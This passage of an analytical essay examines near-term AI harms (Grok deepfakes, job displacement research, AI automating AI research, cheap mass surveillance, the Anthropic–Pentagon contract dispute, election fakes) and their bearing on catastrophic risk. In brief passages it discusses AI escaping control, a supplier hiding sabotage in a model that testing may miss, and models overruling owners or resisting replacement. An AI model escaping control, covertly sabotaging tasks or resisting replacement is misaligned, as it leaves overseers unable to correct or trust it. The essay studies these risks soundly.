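Public pressure worked faster than the law. X restricted Grok within about three weeks, while Ofcom had reached no findings after nine months and the EU's ban took effect after eleven months. The case was easy in one respect, because hardly anyone defends sexual images of children. A dispute over whether a developer had tested properly for dangerous abilities would involve harder questions and could take longer.

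Slow enforcement can still reduce a harm that happens every day, because a fine next year may prevent later fakes. It is much less useful against a single catastrophe, which rules have to prevent the first time. For catastrophic risk, Ofcom's power to demand information in advance would therefore matter more than its power to impose fines afterwards.

The scandal provides little evidence about whether an AI would pursue aims of its own, because Grok made the images when people asked for them. It also doesn't show that xAI could not control Grok, since the company's tiny safety team suggests that it did not try very hard.

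### Access or capability

A sceptic can object that sexual deepfakes spread because they became easy to make, so their growth is no evidence about the dangers of more capable AI. The Grok scandal supports this objection. Nudification apps could already undress people in photographs, and the main change in late December was that many users of a large social network began asking a chatbot to do it. Attempts rose within days, far too quickly for improvements in the model to explain the increase.

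Child abuse videos support it less well. Easier access to the tools of 2024 could hardly have caused the 2025 jump in AI-made videos, because those tools rarely produced convincing video. Better models probably also made each video more harmful, since 65% of the AI-made videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. According to the IWF, better models also widened access, because one program could now do the work of several.

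The objection therefore applies to the millions of Grok images but not to everything the IWF has counted. It also matters less for disasters that people cause deliberately, because access is a large part of the danger. A model that can help make a virus becomes more dangerous when a thousand times as many people can use it, even if its capabilities stay the same. By contrast, a single copy of a superintelligence in one company's data centre might be enough to cause a disaster if it escaped control. The growth of sexual deepfakes gives almost no information about how close anyone is to building such a system.

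## Jobs

Employers have been able to use chatbots cheaply since late 2022. Those who still pay people to do office work often do so because AI can't yet do the whole job. Easy access therefore explains much less about job losses than about sexual deepfakes, which spread largely because they became easy to make.

People discussing AI and employment often confuse what AI can do, what firms use it for and how many people lose work as a result. If a model can draft contracts as well as a junior lawyer, a law firm might still use it for only a third of its drafts because partners don't trust it with the rest. The firm might also take on more clients instead of hiring fewer juniors. So a report that AI can do half of a lawyer's tasks is weak evidence of how many lawyers have lost their jobs.

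### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the US. The paper ranks occupations by exposure, which is roughly how much of the work a language model could help with, and tracks employment by age before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. This estimate controls for shocks to individual firms, so a company that was shrinking overall would not by itself produce the gap.

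The economists' August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no economy-wide job losses from AI, but it did find that young workers' employment in highly exposed occupations had fallen further behind their employment in other occupations. The shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The original 13% figure was based on a different measure.

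Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% from November 2022, while in the less exposed ones it grew by about 10%. Nearly half of the 19% gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and the figure does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Firms also seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. A graduate who gets no reply to an application can't tell whether AI is the reason, which makes it harder to organise people around this harm than around fake nudes.

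Something other than AI could have caused the gap, but the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 seems unlikely to explain all of it. Higher rates hurt technology companies that employ many young programmers, but the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. The gap is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to complement their own work.

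Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education, so part of the apparent effect of AI may be a weak market for graduates. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring, as the original 13% did, have become more sensitive to the researchers' choices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their findings suggestive rather than proof that AI caused the decline.

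Raw US government data show a broadly similar pattern by age and industry. A brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. ChatGPT came out only on 30 November 2022, so if hiring really weakened that year, something other than AI must have started the decline.

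### What the Danish records show

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check which employers had adopted AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations that included accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Their method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change among people who used chatbots and subtracts the change among similar people who didn't. This cancels out any trend that affected both groups equally.

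Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots' average effect on earnings and hours in Denmark was close to zero, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day. Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not drive the fall.

This is the best evidence that something besides AI is hurting young workers, but the comparison could miss some effects of AI. About 40% of workers whose employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training had still used them at work, so the "non-adopting" workplaces had some AI use. Employment could also fall at firms that had not adopted AI, either because they lost business to rivals that use it or because their managers stopped hiring, expecting AI to do the work soon. The records also end in December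 2024, so they cannot explain why the American gap kept widening in 2025 and 2026.

Freelancers might feel the effects sooner, since clients can stop hiring them without laying anyone off. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang on 2.3 million contracts on the freelance platform Upwork, from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%, which is a real loss but a small one for a market where clients can switch to AI overnight. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours, so some freelancers are gaining work, though both companies have an interest in that conclusion.

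### Tests of paid work

AI's ability to do paid work has grown much faster than its measured effect on employment. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 projects that professionals had completed on Upwork, such as animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human experts judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

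The best agent did this on 2.5% of projects when the test came out in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Part of the increase to 15.8% came from a better setup. The early agents could spend at most $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second agent criticising its drafts. The increase therefore overstates how much the models themselves improved, but 15.8% is still a fair measure of what AI could do for clients in mid-2026, because a client can pay for the same setup.

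AI's failures at both doing and checking work still protect many workers. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. An AI judge would often miss such a fake. One built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human experts accepted 6.3%. A business that used AI to replace both the designer and the person who checks the designs would get many bad designs.

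Even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the Remote Labor Index, GDPval (OpenAI's test of professional work) and APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on these tests rise, but point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Real jobs also involve finding out what a client wants and noticing when the plan has changed.

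The research group Epoch AI came closer to real conditions by testing models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. One researcher's earlier attempt to automate his own job had failed on every task. But the score is the share of marking criteria met, so a model could get about 65% by doing two-thirds of every assignment without finishing any of them.

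### Why job losses could come late and then quickly

A small improvement in reliability can make a large difference to whether AI can work alone. Suppose a clerk's day consists of 20 steps, and one wrong step ruins the result. If mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of a perfect day is the reliability on each step multiplied by itself 20 times:

| Reliability on each step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
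|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

If an AI gets 90% of steps right, the employer still needs the clerk. At 99%, one clerk might supervise several copies of the AI. A gain of nine points on a test of single steps could therefore change how many clerks the firm employs. In real work the change would probably be less abrupt, because people catch and correct mistakes.

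Cost can have a similar threshold. A client who gave Fable 5 every project in the Remote Labor Index would spend up to $150 on each and get acceptable work on about one in six, so each success would cost up to $950. The professionals charged $633 per project on average. If Fable 5's success rate doubled and its price halved, the maximum cost per success would fall to about $240. A sensible client would start with work that AI already does well, which is one reason to expect job losses in some occupations long before others.

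Firms also have to reorganise before they can replace workers with AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and that some took on new ones, such as checking the AI's output. They compare this with the early years of computers, which were widely used before they visibly affected productivity statistics. Once firms have reorganised, a better model could reach all of them on the day of its release, whereas a manufacturer has to build and install each industrial robot.

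The age pattern in the American data may partly reflect a delay too. Nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 was under 23 when ChatGPT came out, so most were just starting their careers. A fall in hiring shows up in that group almost immediately, but it reaches older groups only as today's young people age. Experienced workers may also be safer because they have know-how gained through practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, and had risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on such know-how.

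Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ widely. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Employment figures so far look closer to Acemoglu's forecast, but tests of AI's abilities look closer to Amodei's. If job losses lag behind AI's abilities, the evidence could seem to support both forecasts for a while.

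### The same skills automate AI research

Among the harms in these cases, job loss is tied most closely to AI capability. In Scale Labs' analysis of failed projects, the most common problems were poor quality (46%) and missing or unfinished parts (36%). Fixing these problems would require agents that can complete long tasks, use professional software and notice their own mistakes, rather than cheaper or more widely available models. An AI researcher needs the same abilities, plus skill in writing code, which is already one of AI's strengths.

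OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when the company's agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 23% unaided in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over this period, so part of the increase may be due to researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

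OpenAI also found that, by autumn, each of its researchers had agents running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, discussing an earlier figure of 3.1, points out that such numbers do not show how many researchers the agents could replace. The people OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgement. They said that humans had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

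Many catastrophe scenarios depend on AI that speeds up AI research. Such AI helps produce better AI, which speeds up research again. If the cycle becomes fast enough, developers could go from a system they can control to one they cannot before working out how to test it. MIRI's warning that developers must succeed on the first critical try would then be more serious, because they would have less time to prepare.

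There are signs that the cycle has started. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, by a measure that relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic blacked out many of the details METR considered most useful. Progress on clearly defined tasks may also not carry over to research with vague goals, and experiments need chips, whose supply agents cannot increase by working harder.

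Researchers are also finding it harder to measure the AI capabilities relevant to AI R&D, according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that faster progress was creating new dangers. He called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

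Job losses are therefore related to catastrophic risk mainly because the same AI abilities drive both. Tests of how well AI does paid work are a useful warning of that risk, but unemployment is a poor one. Software that poses no catastrophic risk could eliminate customer-service jobs, while an AI laboratory could automate its research with unemployment still low. The laboratory has more reason to automate quickly than most employers do. OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, which few firms would spend on helping an office clerk. Voters who wait for mass unemployment before they demand limits on AI could be years too late.

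### Losing the power to say no

Job loss might also contribute to a catastrophe more directly, by taking away people's bargaining power. Workers can demand better pay and conditions because their employer needs them. When Hollywood's actors went on strike over AI in 2023, they could put pressure on studios because the studios could not make most films without them. If AI could do the acting, a strike would cost the studios very little.

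The argument extends to governments. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes, labour and military service has to keep most of them reasonably content. A state that could tax a few AI companies and use machines for administration and security would have less reason to do so. People might then lose their political influence along with their wages, and they could not recover it by striking or refusing to pay taxes. If this loss became permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, even if everyone had enough to eat.

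Only the beginning of this process is visible in any data. On Upwork, Siddiq and Zhang found that a freelancer's education, experience and ratings became about 7.8% worse at predicting who got hired in the most exposed categories, while the posted hourly rate became a better predictor. This is consistent with skilled workers being less able to charge for their skill. Among American employees, however, the adjustment has so far been mainly in employment and not in base pay, so those who keep their jobs do not seem to have lost much bargaining power.

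Critics can object that people will still be needed because new technology has usually created new tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard have already found some. The earnings of Danish chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, although too few switched to affect the average. But the objection holds only as long as people do the new tasks better than AI, and the argument is about a situation in which AI can learn those tasks too.

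A better objection is that political power does not depend only on work. Most pensioners cannot strike, yet politicians court them because they vote. Citizens could also own shares in AI companies or have a legal right to part of their profits. But someone has to enforce voting and property rights, and pensioners live in societies whose governments still depend on other people's work. The argument is therefore a reason to secure those rights early, while workers can still bargain for them, but it does not show that mass unemployment would inevitably end democracy.

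### Pessimism, policy and petitions

Whether workers will use their influence in time depends on what fear of job loss leads them to demand. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read one of three statements about automation and AI by an imaginary politician, except for a control group, which read nothing. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and lower wages and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. The balanced one combined the two. The statements were political appeals, so the experiment tests the effects of rhetoric more than of information about automation.

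In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions that matched the statements. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (could be chance) |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

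The pessimistic statement made people want more government action but did not make them noticeably more willing to sign anything. This is a warning for campaigners, since people in the American test found messages about jobs the most compelling. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but that is true only of the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement may have added little because 66% of the control group already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

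Only about 3% of participants went on to sign a petition on Change.org, so the 45% greatly overstates how many would act. The effects on policy views had disappeared by the time of a follow-up with 2,991 people about two months later. People over 65 were an exception to the main result, because the pessimistic statement made them 6.7 points more willing to sign. That age group had also responded strongly to messages about jobs in the American test. But the researchers looked at many subgroups, so some would stand out by chance.

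The experiment provides little evidence about whether people want limits on AI development, because none of the nine policies it offered would have slowed that development. The policies included retraining, a universal income, higher unemployment benefits and a tax on firms that use robots. The closest to a limit was stronger regulation of AI and social media, which the survey described mainly in terms of privacy and data. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. However, people given the pessimistic statement were more likely to favour the robot tax than those given the optimistic one.

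Seeing AI do their own work may change which policies people support. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive measures, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. This suggests that people focus on the technology when they see a direct threat, but remain open to almost any remedy when they hear a general warning about the economy.

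The choice of remedy matters a great deal for catastrophic risk. Retraining and income support would help people who lose their jobs but would not slow the development of dangerous systems. A universal income funded by taxes on AI companies might make limits on that development harder to pass, because millions of people would then depend on those companies' growth.

Slower AI development would help workers who fear losing their jobs as well as people who fear a catastrophe. A translator who expects the next model to be good enough to replace her has a direct interest in delaying it, and so does someone who fears that the model after that will be uncontrollable. They would disagree about a law that only kept AI out of offices, because it could save the translator's job while leaving AI companies free to automate their own research.

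## Surveillance

AI can already do much of the work of reading other people's messages. Governments and companies have long collected more than their staff could read or watch. Police could search intercepted messages for the word "protest", but they would miss anyone who wrote "picnic" instead. A language model can read every message, work out from the context what "picnic" means, and write a note on whoever seems to be organising a protest.

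### The cost of reading everything

Suppose the government of a country of 50 million people already has everyone's messages and phone calls. The cost of having a model read them depends on a few assumptions:

- Each person sends 50 messages a day of ten words each, and speaks on the phone for 20 minutes at 150 words a minute. That makes 3,500 words. Counting only what people send or say avoids counting any conversation twice.
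- AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. *AI Is Getting Cheaper* (2026) equates 17,000 tokens with roughly 12,000 words, so each person produces about 5,000 tokens a day.
- The model reads everything once and writes almost nothing back, and the government pays the list price.

**5,000 tokens × 50 million people × 365 days ≈ 91 trillion tokens a year**

In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million tokens. *Insane Pace of AI* (2026) gives a price of 1.1 cents per million tokens for models about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The last column of the table applies Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

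| Quality of model | Price per million tokens | Yearly cost | Yearly cost after a 13-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | $114 million | $8.8 million |
| GPT-3.5 | $0.011 | $1 million | $77,000 |

Reading everything at 250 words a minute would take about 1.5 million people working eight hours a day, every day of the year. A government could also have the cheaper model read everything and pass the most suspicious 1% to GPT-5, at a total cost of about $2.1 million.

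The 13-fold figure comes from benchmarks, and nobody has measured it for reading private conversations. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even at the threefold rate, the GPT-5 bill would drop to about $35 million within a year.

The sum leaves out the cost of transcribing the calls, which come to 365 billion minutes of speech a year. At an assumed tenth of a cent per minute, transcription would cost $365 million, three times as much as having GPT-5 read the text. Even so, transcription and reading together would cost less than $10 per person. The government would also have to pay for collecting the data and for officers to act on it, but a shortage of human readers would no longer protect people from surveillance.

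Mistakes are a bigger obstacle for some governments than for others. If the model wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day, it would produce 50,000 false suspects a day. Police who must convince a judge could not investigate them all, but a government that mainly wants people to be afraid might not mind the errors.

### Faces, immigrants and idioms

London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. In the year to September 2025 the force scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests as a result. It counted ten false alerts, which is a low error rate, but eight of them involved black people. Officers check each alert before acting. This accuracy is reassuring only if the list is legitimate, because the police could use the same cameras to find dissidents just as reliably.

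American immigration agents use face recognition with fewer checks. Their phone app, Mobile Fortify, compares a photograph taken in the street with government databases. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that the app had returned two wrong names for one detained woman. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said immigration officials had told the committee that they treated a match as definitive and could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. One case is little evidence of how often the app is wrong, but if agents trust the app over documents, a citizen has no easy way to correct a false match.

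A leaked dataset that TechCrunch described in March 2025 shows the change from keywords to language models in China. It held 133,000 pieces of text for a model to sort by political sensitivity, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. One item used an old idiom about monkeys scattering when their tree falls, which hints at the collapse of a regime without naming one. A keyword filter would probably have missed it. The leak doesn't show who ran the system or whether anyone was punished because of it.

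In the formula for how a harm grows, lower cost and greater capability both increase the harm from surveillance. Cheaper tokens let a government read more people's messages, and better models let it learn more from each message.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over whether a contract should limit the use of AI for surveillance. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*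 (2026).

Anthropic argued that surveillance law had fallen behind AI. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", and can do this for everyone at once. On this view, a promise to obey the law would still allow the most worrying use. Amodei also argued that current AI was too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person.

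Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the department thought the restrictions were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered them. The department also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Its deeper objection was to a supplier having any say. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call for permission when it needed an exception, but an officer in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a company to answer.

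The negotiations broke down in February 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses. |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announces that Anthropic is a "supply chain risk" and forbids military contractors to do any business with it. |
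| 3 March | Hegseth formally makes the designation, and Anthropic receives notice the next day. |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the measures. |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation before it. |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic. |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the government by two votes to one. |
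| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case. |

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court that there were two cases because the government had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that the department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the same restrictions were in force. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin also found that Anthropic could not see,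 change or switch off a model once the department was running it.

The majority in Washington worried about what Anthropic might do before delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This is a real problem because buyers cannot check an AI model for hidden behaviour by reading through it, and testing may not reveal it. But the problem applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of malice (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

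The two rulings can both be in force. The first cancelled the government-wide ban and the order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and the second lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. The government's appeal against the March injunction was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. In late November the full Washington court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would.

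The government has the better argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and if the law permits too much surveillance, Congress is the proper body to change it. Thayer (2026) makes a similar point for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objecting to a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses". That is a good reason to switch to another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude for non-military work.

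Neither court decided whether the government may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale. The contract would have been a weak barrier in any case, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised such concerns. A government could also avoid needing a supplier's consent by downloading a model to read everyone's messages. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best freely downloadable models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading ones.

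In July, a defence bill in Congress contained language against designating American companies as supply chain risks for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). That language would protect companies that refuse the terms, but not citizens from companies that accept them.

### How a government could become impossible to remove

Surveillance could contribute to a catastrophe in which AI does exactly what it is told. Dictators need people to read letters, guard prisons and fire on crowds, and these people sometimes refuse. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 East Germans marched through Leipzig, the security forces held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The regime had known that people were unhappy. Its secret police, the Stasi, employed around 90,000 people full-time to watch a population of 16 million.

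AI could remove both weaknesses of such a regime. It can watch everyone without needing many clerks, and it could eventually replace many of the soldiers and police who might change sides. Anthropic's two restrictions are therefore connected, because a regime can use surveillance to find its opponents and autonomous weapons to attack them without relying on soldiers who might refuse. Amodei touches on this in his statement when he says that such weapons cannot be relied on to show the judgement that professional troops do. The loss of workers' bargaining power would weaken citizens further.

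Better surveillance also has a disproportionate effect on conspiracies, because one careless member can expose everybody. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, and informers have a 2% chance of catching each of them while they prepare. If these chances are independent, the plot has a 67% chance of staying secret. If AI raises the chance of catching each person to 20%, that falls to about 1%. These numbers are invented, and real plotters would learn to avoid their phones, but doing so would make it harder for them to recruit strangers.

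A dictatorship like this in one country would be a catastrophe for its people, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if it lasted and covered enough of the world to decide humanity's future. It can arise gradually, which fits Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk, though a coup could also complete the process overnight.

East Germany fell despite its surveillance, which did not fix the economy, and Moscow would no longer send troops to save the regime. AI would not necessarily solve such problems either. Dictators also die, and their successors fight over who takes control of the surveillance system. A general with access to it could use it against the ruler. These are good reasons to doubt that surveillance could keep any government in power forever. But East Germany's fall is less reassuring about AI surveillance states, because it happened partly because soldiers could refuse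 to shoot. It would also be bad enough if such a government lasted a century.

Encryption is another limit, because a government cannot intercept a message and feed it to a model if only the sender and the recipient can read it. This would remove many of the messages included in the calculation for reading everything. Encryption doesn't hide who contacted whom, where a phone has been or whose face passed a camera, and a government can order companies to scan messages on the phone before encrypting them. Law can cover some of these gaps. For example, Congress could require a warrant for the data that agencies now buy. Amodei notes that these purchases have drawn opposition from both parties. But courts and legislatures restrain a government only while it obeys them, so legislatures should pass such laws before they are needed.

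### Obedient machines

Preventing a would-be dictator from using AI for surveillance requires different rules from preventing loss of control of AI. California's SB 53 covers only single deadly or costly incidents, and a surveillance system could frighten a whole country into silence without causing such an incident. Warrants, independent courts and public records of what agencies buy would help against a would-be dictator, but not against a superintelligence with its own goals.

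Some measures could reduce one danger and worsen the other. A developer that learned to make AI perfectly obedient would have solved much of the problem of control, but that AI would also be ideal for a secret police force. A model that refused to help round up protesters would hinder a dictator, but people who fear losing control of AI have reason to worry about models that overrule their owners. The Washington judges had a similar worry about Claude. One compromise is a model that openly declines certain tasks but never sabotages them or resists being replaced. A government buying the model would then know its limits, but could still replace it with a more compliant one.

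The aims of reducing near-term AI harms and preventing catastrophe conflict most directly over surveillance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if some future technology let almost anyone destroy a city, only very extensive surveillance might prevent it. To illustrate, he imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones while AI checked the recordings for signs of danger. He did not recommend building this system at once, and recognised that it could serve a tyrant. The argument is still uncomfortable because cheap AI makes both the weapon and the surveillance more practical.

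Most proposals about AI itself require far less intrusion, and rules for a few dozen companies need not extend to 50 million people. Training the most powerful models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Inspectors could count the chips and check what they are used for without reading any private messages.

Preventing misuse by ordinary users is more intrusive. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. These may stop someone who wants help with a nerve agent, but they also mean that software checks what everyone else types. The version for national security agencies cannot intervene. It only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. This arrangement gives private citizens less privacy than a government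 with far more power to do harm, though there are sound reasons for keeping military secrets from a contractor.

Once people can run a dangerous model at home, nobody can monitor its use without looking inside their computers. Testing models before release, and withholding the weights of those that could help make a weapon of mass destruction, would avoid much of that intrusion. But this would also leave the most capable models with a few companies and the governments that can pressure them. Someone who mainly fears dictatorship could reasonably object, and would want outside auditors to watch the government's use of AI as closely as the companies watch their customers.

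## Election misinformation and AI persuasion

Before the 2024 elections, many people expected AI to flood voters with convincing lies. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quotes the World Economic Forum's claim in January 2024 that misinformation and disinformation were the most severe short-term risk facing the world. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says the American presidential election was supposed to be the "first AI election", with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. According to CJR's *Mindless Reply* (2024), the press had already "panicked" in spring 2023 over a Republican advertisement made with AI.

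### The elections of 2024

The best-known AI fake of the 2024 American campaign was a January phone call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's asked New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician from New Orleans made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Two false stories, about people eating pets and about hurricane relief, dominated the last weeks of the campaign, and the security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven the spread of either.

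To check whether the rest of the world had fared worse, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. They judged the other 39 deceptive, and estimated that each would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI, to pay a video editor or a voice actor.

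Many election forgeries were made without AI. Someone cut the word "not" from a real video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which recorded false claims about the American election, found seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI-generated fakes.

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, so in this review they were partly judging their own forecast. The database contains only cases that somebody noticed, and it doesn't show how many people believed each fake. AI saves only a few hundred dollars on one video, but a propagandist who wanted a different message for each of a million voters would save hundreds of millions. The review is therefore good evidence about the fakes people feared in 2024, but little evidence about messages tailored to individual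 voters.

### Why cheaper fakes changed little

Kapoor and Narayanan explain the result through supply and demand. AI made false content cheaper to produce, but there was already more of it than anyone could read. A voter who looks at 40 political posts a day will still look at 40 if the number of fakes online rises tenfold. The fakes compete for the same attention, and their makers still have to get people to see them.

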